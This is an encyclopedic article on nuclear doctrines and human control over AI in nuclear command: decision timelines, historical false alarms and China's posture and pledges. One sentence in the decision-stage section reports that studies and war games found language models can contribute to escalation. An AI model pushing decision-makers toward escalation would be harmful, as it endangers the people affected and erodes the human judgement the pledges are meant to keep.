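# National nuclear doctrines and human control over AI in nuclear command

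## Nuclear doctrine, nuclear command and where AI can enter

Nuclear doctrine is a state's set of principles for when, why and how it would use nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, but not India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. Each arsenal has a system of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), made up of the people, sensors, links and procedures that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry the order to the forces. The United States began automating parts of its system in the 1950s, and militaries are now weighing how much of this work to give to artificial intelligence (AI). Seven of the nine governments have promised in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. How much such a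 promise rules out depends on the state's doctrine, because a state that intends to fire within minutes of a warning has to rely on computers far more than one that can wait.

### What a doctrine settles

Any doctrine has to settle what would trigger nuclear use, how soon the weapons would be launched, what they would hit and who gives the order.

Doctrines on when to use nuclear weapons differ mainly over no first use, a pledge never to use them unless an enemy has done so first. China makes this pledge without conditions, while India makes an exception for chemical and biological attack. The United States refuses to make it, for reasons given in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Correll, then the nominee to head US Strategic Command, which plans and conducts US nuclear operations, argued that the pledge would remove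 an ambiguity that helps to deter large conventional, chemical and biological attacks. Correll added that allies who lost faith in American protection might build their own nuclear weapons.

States also choose when to retaliate. A state that has detected incoming missiles can launch under attack, which means firing before they land, or it can ride out the attack and decide only after nuclear weapons have exploded. Retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack is called a second strike, and it requires forces that would survive, such as submarines at sea. Missiles in fixed silos create pressure to launch early, because an enemy knows where they are and could destroy them on the ground. Usage of these terms varies. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the US system, reserves "launch under attack" for firing after the first detonations and calls the earlier option "launch on tactical warning".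 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) argues that a state without silo missiles would not need to launch on a warning, so a mistaken warning would carry less risk, whether or not AI had produced it.

A state's choice of targets determines how much information its command system needs. Under minimum deterrence, a state keeps only the forces thought necessary to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. The obvious targets are cities, whose locations are fixed. A state that wants to destroy an opponent's missiles and command posts needs more weapons and current data on where those targets are, so AI that finds and tracks targets is much more useful to it.

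In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Some other states assign the decision to a council, at least on paper. A state may also pre-delegate, that is, authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, in case the leadership dies or loses contact. Hays describes a US flag officer aboard an airborne command post who can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures if the centres on the ground fail.

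A government's public statements about its nuclear doctrine are its declaratory policy. Its operational plans are secret and may differ. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fire on warning, after the first detonations or only once the whole attack is over, and according to Hays its plans contain elements of all three. A state may also announce no first use while keeping forces that would let it strike first, and outsiders cannot be sure whether its plans match the pledge. A pledge about human control is also declaratory policy and deserves the same caution.

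### What counts as AI

The label "AI" covers software of very different ages. In a rule-based program, engineers write out each instruction, so a person can in principle trace how an input led to an output. SAGE, the air-defence network the United States began building in the early 1950s, used large computers to turn radar data into aircraft tracks. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System filtered cluttered radar returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellites of the Defense Support Program could detect missile plumes by their infrared signature.

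A machine-learning program adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, to capture the patterns in a set of examples, instead of following written rules. Lin explains that a person who inspects the parameters generally cannot derive an understandable rule from them. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are machine-learning systems that have learned from enormous quantities of text and generate new text in reply to a request.

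The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists, reports that US nuclear forces use rule-based AI at several points, for instance to merge data from different command centres for early warning. According to the same record, the US is probably exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether it has any interest in generative models. Lin holds that nobody outside government knows how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much of what the workshop called "classic AI" is older automation that is now labelled AI.

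### From sensor to launch

Command systems differ between states, and so does the meaning of NC3. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that in China NC3 refers mainly to software for command and control, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. The American system is by far the best documented, so the sequence below follows it. Its designers had to ensure that the weapons would always fire when the president ordered it, and never otherwise.

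**Sensing.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the polar routes. Automation at this stage is old and well documented, and machine learning is in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, reducing false tracks. The US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with using AI to separate missile trajectories from clutter.

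**Assessment.** Somebody then has to decide whether the signals amount to an attack. US practice calls for agreement between independent kinds of sensor, typically satellite and radar, before leaders put much trust in a warning. Rule-based software already merges the data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for more ambitious technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Other uses have only been proposed, such as comparing a suspected launch with the recorded signatures of known missiles or spotting a faulty sensor by its unusual readings. Agahi points out that all these tools may lack the grasp of the political situation needed to decide whether a detected launch is a threat.

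**Presentation to the leader.** As a warning becomes more certain, officers hold a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. They first assess the data, then bring in the president, the secretary of defense and the senior commanders. AI could sort the incoming reports, summarise them or draft options. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", so this use is planned, but no tools have been named. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Hays rates automated sorting of information as a medium risk because it changes how leaders see the situation and may bias their decisions.

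**Decision.** A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase with the war plans, and the president picks a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. Analysts have discussed software that would simulate an adversary's reactions or model paths of escalation, but there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. Su and colleagues observe that this scarcity pushes developers towards language models, and that several studies and war games have found that such models can contribute to escalation. Lin found no serious proposal to let a computer make the choice itself.

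**Authentication.** The president proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps with him or nearby. Participants in the federation's workshop thought AI might help to verify identities and signals, but they were only discussing the possibility.

**Transmission.** The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into short encrypted messages and sends them by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. AI could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than operators can. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software agents to defend critical military networks, but their use in nuclear communications is so far only an idea. Rerouting also carries a risk, because a path that happens to bypass a key official shifts authority without anyone having decided to do so.

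**Launch.** Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together. Most US weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. AI might monitor this stage for anomalies, but again nobody has documented such a use. The benefit of speeding up this stage is doubtful, because engineers designed the locks partly to slow the process and a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled.

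**Termination.** The president can also order the use of nuclear weapons to stop. To do so, the president must know what has survived on each side and still be able to reach it. Analysts have proposed using AI to assess damage faster from satellite and radar data and intercepted signals. Hays considers this useful but also dangerous, because a tool that recommends the next strike can keep a war going.

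Two other uses of AI, predictive maintenance and war planning, fall outside the sequence. The workshop's participants had little concern about predictive maintenance, which identifies parts for technicians to replace before they fail. They reasonably placed war planning among the higher risks, because planners write the list of options in peacetime and the president would be offered any flawed option along with the others.

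Evidence from other countries is thin. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who judges that both the United States and China show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. "Nuclear-related" is a broad term, and signs of integration are weaker evidence than a documented system.

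### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in relation to an automatic system, and the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A US missile crew works this way, since no missile launches until two officers have validated an order and acted on it.

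With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has an automatic mode that engages incoming missiles unless the operator intervenes. The arrangement is tempting when many missiles arrive at once. Defense One (2025) quotes an attendee at a US missile-defence symposium on the problem of sorting dozens or hundreds of incoming missiles, which AI can do much faster than people. It also reports a contractor's view that humans could still oversee the firing.

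A naval mine is an example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. Once a ship has laid the mine, its own trigger sets it off with nobody watching. The nuclear counterpart would be a computer that launched missiles whenever its sensors registered an attack, and that no one could interrupt.

"Human control", the phrase in most government pledges, is wider than any of these and has no agreed definition. It means little unless the stage it covers is specified. Suppose software does all the work before the decision. A machine-learning program marks a group of radar tracks as missiles. Another program combines them with satellite data and reports an attack with high confidence, a language model condenses the reports to half a page, and a planning tool ranks the responses. The president reads the page, chooses a response and authenticates. Nothing can launch without that approval, so a human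 is in the loop. But every fact behind the approval came from software, and the president has no other source to check it against. Lin uses a similar chain to argue that the existing pledges do not go far enough. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the president even less likely to withhold approval.

Leaders have depended on instruments to detect an attack since the first warning radars, but older warning systems had two protections. Satellite and radar data could conflict, and officers could ask whether an attack was plausible that day. AI need not remove either protection. It weakens the first if a single model processes both streams of data, because one error can then look like agreement between two sensors. It weakens the second if officers merely pass on the model's score. The Federation of American Scientists records less concern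 about outputs that people can check without time pressure, and doctrine largely determines how much time they have.

The table gives the starting positions of the nine states. Its last column follows the Arms Control Association, which in July 2026 listed pledges by seven governments and none by North Korea or Israel. Outside the United States, the rules on launch authority are often only partly public, so the third column names the person or body usually understood to hold that authority.

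| State | First-use policy | Launch authority | Pledge on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No first use | Top party leadership, through the Central Military Commission | Yes |
| France | First use possible | President | Yes |
| Russia | First use possible | President | Yes |
| United Kingdom | First use possible | Prime minister | Yes |
| United States | First use possible | President alone | Yes |
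| India | No first use, except after chemical or biological attack | Political council under the prime minister | Yes |
| Pakistan | First use possible | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | Yes |
| North Korea | First use possible | Kim Jong Un | No |
| Israel | None declared; does not confirm having nuclear weapons | Not public | No |

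## How a doctrine sets the time available for a decision

A state that may want to fire its missiles before an enemy's missiles land has to detect the attack, decide how to respond and transmit the order while the enemy's missiles are in the air. This deadline creates a demand for automation, because people working by hand cannot combine satellite and radar data in a few minutes. A state prepared to ride out an attack has no such deadline, provided that enough of its weapons survive and someone with the authority to order their use survives too.

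US officials have linked the need for speed to automation. In June 1980, after a run of false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Jimmy Carter suggested answers to public questions. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that short missile flight times made a "semi automated" warning system necessary to merge sensor data and get it to the leadership quickly.

Doctrine determines how much depends on the warning. Brown explained in the same memorandum that the United States had once kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Better warning allowed the air force to keep them on the ground, but crews then had to get ready at every alarm, however implausible. A false alarm used some fuel and interrupted the crews' sleep, but missiles launched from silos on the same alarm could not have been recalled.

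### The time budget

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a leading critic of American launch procedures, worked out a timetable for a Russian missile attack on the United States. The figures below come from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), with the short gaps between steps counted as part of the next step.

| Step | Minutes after enemy launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
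| Satellite detects the missile's hot plume | 0–1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | 1–4 | 3 |
| Officers reach the president and connect advisers | 4–9 | 5 |
| Head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | 9–10 | 1 |
| **President deliberates** | **10–17** | **7** |
| President states a choice and authenticates | 17–17.5 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon formats and sends the order | 17.5–20 | 2.5 |
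| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 2 |
| Silo missiles leave in a salvo | 22–27 | 5 |
| First enemy warheads explode | 27–30 | up to 3 in reserve |

The president has an estimated seven of the 30 minutes to decide. Other estimates are lower. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best, and Blair himself said "roughly six minutes" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. All these estimates are reconstructions of partly secret procedures that nobody has used in a real attack. They also assume that everyone joins the conference in time, but Blair notes that some senior advisers have failed to do so in exercises and real alerts.

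The time is even shorter in practice because the ground radars detect the missiles only 10 to 15 minutes after launch. The second, independent confirmation therefore arrives while the president is already deliberating.

By Blair's figures, the steps needed to launch the first silo missile, excluding deliberation, take ten minutes if the president is already on the line and fifteen if officers need five minutes to reach the president. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast has no standard flight time. If it lands before those steps can be finished, no silo missile can leave first, however fast the president decides.

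Submarine missiles can arrive sooner. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, American radars of the 1960s would have given three to seven minutes' warning of a launch off the North American coast. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, received a call reporting that a radar had detected a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had in fact picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit.

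Satellites can add some time by detecting the launch, but a flatter trajectory can cancel that gain. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that submarine missiles flown low could arrive in about the time it takes to launch a silo missile. The CIA judged in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) that the Soviet Union was unlikely to fly them that way, though it might move a few submarines closer. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

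Launching under attack is realistic only against missiles that come from far away. No improvement in software would give the president time to think if a submarine fired a missile at the capital. In that case, the state has to rely on weapons and a successor that survive the strike, or on launch authority delegated in advance.

The timetable also suggests that technology influences doctrine as well as being influenced by it. In the early 1960s, radar gave the United States about 15 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack. Blair's steps after detection take 14 minutes without any deliberation, so a launch on radar warning alone would have been barely possible under today's procedure. Satellites later extended the warning to 25 to 30 minutes. By the late 1970s, launch under attack was an established option in American war plans.

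### How often an alarm would be real

A short deadline would matter less if alarms were nearly always right, but attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will mostly produce false ones. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system would detect 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

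(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. Put differently, 100,000 days would bring roughly one real alarm and a hundred false ones. If engineers cut the false alarms tenfold, there would be ten false alarms for each real one, and the probability would rise to only about 9%. Perfect detection would hardly change the result. To make an alarm as likely to be true as false, the false alarms would have to fall a hundredfold.

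Adding a second sensor helps far more. If each sensor has the error rates above, their errors are fully independent, and the system reports an attack only when both agree, an alarm is real about 91% of the time. A fault or model shared by both sensors would remove this gain, which depends entirely on their errors being independent.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on political circumstances as much as on engineering. In a crisis where the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, a single-sensor alarm is real about half the time. An officer who doubts an alarm because international tensions are low is making the same calculation informally. A crisis removes that reason for doubt, even though a chip is just as likely to fail then as at any other time.

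The assumed rate of false alarms is, if anything, too low for Cold War systems. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarms of 1980 and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conferences that duty officers held over suspicious signals. There were 78 about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four alarms since the start of 1979 went to a second stage with more senior officers, about one every five months. One of these concerned real Soviet missiles, fired in a training exercise. None reached the third stage, which brings in the president.

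A leader whose doctrine calls for firing on warning has to choose between launching on an alarm that may well be false and risking the loss of the silo missiles. A leader who can wait may respond to the same alarm by taking shelter and getting the bombers into the air, and will know within half an hour whether any warheads have exploded. Software that removes false alarms is useful to both leaders, but only the first has to rely on it to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake.

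### The false alarms of 1960 to 1983

In the best-documented cases, the people who rejected an alarm had a second source of information to check it against.

In October 1960 the new early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The warning staff quickly understood that the report was false.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a real attack. Software simulating a Soviet attack was being tested on a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian warning headquarters, and somehow passed into the live display. The screens showed a mass raid, including more than 200 submarine missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed Brown's explanation to the national security adviser for the president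 to read. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. They received some data directly from satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that a conference had judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. Low US–Soviet tension also encouraged scepticism, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

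Other sources complicate Brown's account. In a heading to another release of documents, the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. But NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the alarm very probably false almost from the start. Brown had reason to reassure the president, and NORAD had reason to want to look competent, so the six-minute figure remains uncertain.

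Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI assigned to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, since a realistic training tape supplies everything the sensors would report. Brown's account supports a narrower conclusion, because the direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed no attack while the simulation was on NORAD's display. A model that received only NORAD's processed output would have mistaken the simulation for an attack, but one that also received the direct feeds would have had data contradicting the alarm, though it might still have judged the attack real.

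Seven months later a 46-cent chip failed in a device that passed NORAD's messages to other command posts. The device normally sent zeros to show that no missiles were coming, and the faulty chip replaced some of them with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200, though NORAD's own screens never showed the false data. In under two minutes Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Hart and Goldwater found that the duty officers distrusted the display because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

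According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the formal conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. The officers had privately concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but an intercontinental missile would have landed before the conference ended. Three days later the fault recurred, and a software patch meant to catch it failed. Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. He also worried that after enough false alarms somebody might ignore a real one.

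In a much-told story from this period, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

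Brown concluded that "human safeguards" would catch any false alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the same collection summarises, argued that if the faults had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers, or worse. Sagan also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for organisational failures. The documents offer some support for this, since before the 1979 alarm NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and had not received the money.

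In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). Sunlight reflected from cloud tops had caused the alert (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world*, 2018). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and radar had not confirmed the five reported.

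Evidence about Soviet doctrine suggests that the Soviet Union would not have fired on a satellite warning, as the popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war assumes. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In the 1980s they were working towards a faster option, but even that involved waiting for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. The most drastic step open to the General Staff and the political leaders was a preliminary command, which would have made retaliation possible but would not have launched any missiles.

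One American specialist in nuclear command did not accept this reading, and thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Nobody can know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and he did not know either. His judgement took courage, because the system's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment. But if the account of Soviet doctrine is right, others would still have had time to correct a mistake by Petrov.

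### When waiting is not safe, and when AI buys time

A promise not to strike first does not by itself give a state more time to decide. If an enemy could destroy most of the state's weapons on the ground, the state faces the same deadline as one that plans to launch early. This is one reason to watch China's investment in early warning. Missile flight times are even shorter between neighbours such as India and Pakistan. AI can also create this deadline without being part of the command system. Lin points out that an opponent who used AI and better sensors to find submarines would threaten the forces that make it safe to wait.

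Leaders may be more vulnerable than weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president dies before acting, it will be very hard to get a valid decision from a successor. The same fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after the loss of its leadership.

Analysts disagree about whether to remove the deadline altogether. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted the United States to give up launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack and direct a second strike. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress ordered, recommended keeping the ability to fire promptly because it complicates an enemy's planning and because a president might need to act before losing the missiles or contact with them. The National Security Archive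 (2019) records an earlier disagreement, in which the science adviser Richard Garwin saw launch on warning as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, condemned it in the Washington Post.

Both sides want forces and communications that can survive an attack, because a president who can count on them is under less pressure to decide quickly. Chambers and colleagues also describe the American forces as highly survivable already. That weakens the argument that prompt launch is necessary, so the case for it rests mainly on how it affects an enemy's calculations.

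AI could also lengthen the time for a decision. Hays suggests that clearer and more certain warning data would allow longer conferences with more people. Lin agrees that AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, although it might also produce more mistaken ones. In Blair's timetable, assessment takes three of the thirty minutes, so even an instant and faultless assessment would raise the president's seven minutes only to ten. Getting the president and the advisers on the line takes longer than assessment, and a better classifier would not shorten that step.

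Larger gains in decision time would have to come from warning before the launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of the signs that an enemy is preparing to act, so that leaders can start weighing their options hours or days earlier. AI could help sift that intelligence. But preparations for an attack can look much like an exercise or a defensive alert, so false alarms would be harder to rule out than they are for a missile in flight. Leaders would have time to check an early alarm, unless they responded by putting their own forces on alert, which the other side's analysts would then have to interpret.

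## China: no first use, a minimum force and faster warning

China is the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states that promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It restated the promise in two 2025 white papers, one on national security in May and one on arms control in November. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that both white papers also rule out nuclear threats against states without nuclear weapons and commit China to keeping its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires.

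The November paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025), describes a "lean and effective" force and lists what China is improving: early warning, command and control, rapid response, survivability and the ability to get missiles through defences. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, points out that "lean and effective" is a traditional phrase, which suggests that policy has not changed even though the arsenal has grown. China's chief arms control diplomat told the NPT review conference in April 2026 that no first use and the minimum level were among the policies that "will not change" (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*).

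China does not define its minimum force as a specific number of weapons. The force has to be large enough for some of it to survive a first strike and get past missile defences, so the minimum rises whenever an opponent gets better at finding missiles or shooting them down. China can therefore double its arsenal without changing its doctrine.

### Central control and separate storage

The State Council Information Office says that command of China's nuclear forces is highly centralised and that units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces under Xi Jinping. Most other details come from sources outside China. According to a 2024 study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, cited by Saalman, a nuclear order would most likely go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional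 campaigns. China also has command posts underground, on the road and in the air, which would help its leaders keep control after a strike.

China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Before a launch, crews had to bring out the warheads, mount them and move the missiles to their firing positions. This took hours or more, much longer than the half hour an intercontinental missile needs to arrive, so a faster computer at headquarters would have saved only a few minutes. Storing the warheads separately was also a physical form of human control. A false alarm could have set off preparations, but many people would have had to carry them out before any missile could be launched, and the leadership would have had time to learn that no warheads had landed.

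The official account of alert levels is compatible with this practice. In its national report to the review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes a "moderate level of alert" in normal times. If China comes under nuclear threat, the commission raises the alert to prepare for a counterstrike. If China then suffers a nuclear attack, China strikes back. The forces would thus normally have time during a crisis to get ready before any attack.

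### Silo missiles and early warning

China's growing arsenal puts this slow sequence in doubt. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s for 2024 and kept the 2030 forecast. US intelligence also believes that China has put intercontinental missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026).

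All of these estimates come from the US government. China publishes no figures, and Chinese academics have told American counterparts that Western assessments are exaggerated. The white paper does little to resolve this disagreement. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) observes that it gives only a limited view of the reasons for the build-up.

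Silos can serve a state that plans to ride out an attack, because an enemy who cannot tell full silos from empty ones has to spend warheads on all of them. They also suit a state that intends to fire on warning, because a missile in a silo can launch within minutes if its warhead is already mounted. The American count is of missiles in silos and does not show whether their warheads are mounted.

The purpose of the sensors is also unclear. The study Saalman cites lists over-the-horizon radars, early-warning satellites and radars for spotting low-flying cruise missiles, though Saalman calls some of this development "alleged". The Pentagon believes that China is working towards what it calls an early warning counterstrike, a form of launch under attack. The Chinese government's list of improvements, which puts early warning and rapid response side by side, is consistent with that, but also with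 a more cautious plan, because warning gives mobile launchers time to scatter and leaders time to reach shelter.

Firing on warning would break China's no-first-use pledge if the warning were false. If American missiles were really on their way, the United States would already have used nuclear weapons, and a Chinese launch would be retaliation. But a launch on a false alarm would make China the first user, even though its leaders believed they were keeping the pledge. The pledge would then be only as reliable as the warning system, and China's operators have had far less time than American operators to discover how such a system fails.

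AI may already have some part in this. Saalman's survey of technical, media and industry reports found AI functions for situational awareness in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms. Such reports often repeat manufacturers' claims about their products, and they do not show that anyone in the nuclear chain depends on the software. China's general direction is better documented. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions belong to people.

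### How AI-aided tracking threatens a second strike

China's mobile launchers are meant to survive because an enemy does not know where they are. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI could undermine this protection. In Saalman's summary, they wrote that better reconnaissance had made China and Russia more afraid of American technology for tracking mobile launchers. Such technology would make deterrence less stable if it weakened the belief that China could retaliate, even if it could not find every launcher.

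Some invented numbers show why. Suppose China has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, an attacker finds and destroys each of them with probability p, and missile defences stop a share d of the warheads launched in reply. The expected number that arrive is

100 × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

With p at 50% and no defences, 50 warheads arrive. If better tracking raises p to 90%, 10 arrive, and defences that stop half of those leave 5. With p at 95% and the same defences, the average is between 2 and 3. Planners in Beijing do not know p and have to guess it from what they can learn about American satellites, drones and software. A cautious planner will guess high. The worst case is also worse than these averages suggest, because software that recognises one launcher will probably recognise others of the same type, so many could be lost together.

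Destroying a moving launcher is much harder than photographing it. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight, so it could be anywhere the roads and terrain allow within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker needs either weapons close by or continuous tracking. AI is useful for tracking because satellites and drones collect more images than analysts can look at, and a program could match one sighting of a truck with the next. Tunnels, bad weather and decoys still interrupt the tracking.

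Searching for submarines is a different problem because seawater blocks radar and most light, so the search relies mainly on sound. Machine learning can pick out a faint pattern in a noisy recording, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached a microphone. China now sends nuclear-armed submarines on regular patrols. Its fleet is small, so an opponent who could follow even one or two boats would threaten a large part of the force at sea.

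If Chinese leaders concluded that too few weapons would survive, they could build more missiles or hide them better, and neither would make a decision more urgent. They could also mount warheads in peacetime or prepare to fire on warning, which would cut the time for a decision from hours or days to minutes. China could do all of this without changing its no-first-use pledge, though striking first would break it. Chen and Zhu warned that AI would increase the pressure to strike first, since leaders might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

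The two authors also wrote that a defender could attack the enemy's sensors, feed misleading data to its AI or use other deception, but they thought that this might itself cause accidental escalation. An attack on American satellites during a crisis, for example, would look like preparation for a nuclear strike. They were more hopeful about strengthening silos, and suggested that better reconnaissance could give more credible information to governments that distrust each other. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgements. Another Chinese specialist, Lu Chuanying, worried instead that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave officials doubting its output in an emergency.

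These are academic arguments, and Saalman cautions that Chinese writing on the subject draws heavily on American sources, so part of the fear may come from those sources. Official statements provide some evidence of the fear. In its 2026 report, the foreign ministry objects that Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, seeks to defeat missiles before they are launched. To do that, the United States would first have to find them. Rust adds that Chinese analysts have long named American missile defence as a main reason for enlarging the arsenal.

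### The wording on human control, 2021 to 2025

China's first formal statement, a position paper on military AI that it gave to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021, did not address nuclear weapons. In it, China said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. China did not define "relevant", and a human on the loop would be enough to meet the demand. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was no more specific, asking all countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI.

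Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024, and the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point, and Asia Financial called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries. Its origin is unclear. Saalman traces it to talks on AI that the two governments held in Geneva that May, but Asia Financial reported that those talks were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions.

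The Lima sentence covers only the decision, not the software that may shape it. That gap matters far more if China fires on warning than if it waits until warheads have exploded.

A year later, in its white paper of November 2025, the government again left out the nuclear wording. It called for people to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The passage also lacks the 2021 demand that people be able to suspend a system at any time.

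Saalman reads the return to the broader wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. China is quickly modernising its nuclear forces and AI, and a government unsure what its future warning system will need might well avoid a precise commitment.

The change could also be less deliberate. The sentence appears in a chapter on new technologies, after outer space and cyberspace, not in the chapter on nuclear arms. The officials who drafted it may have reused China's standard language on military AI, and they had no obvious reason to mention a joint statement with an American president who had since left office.

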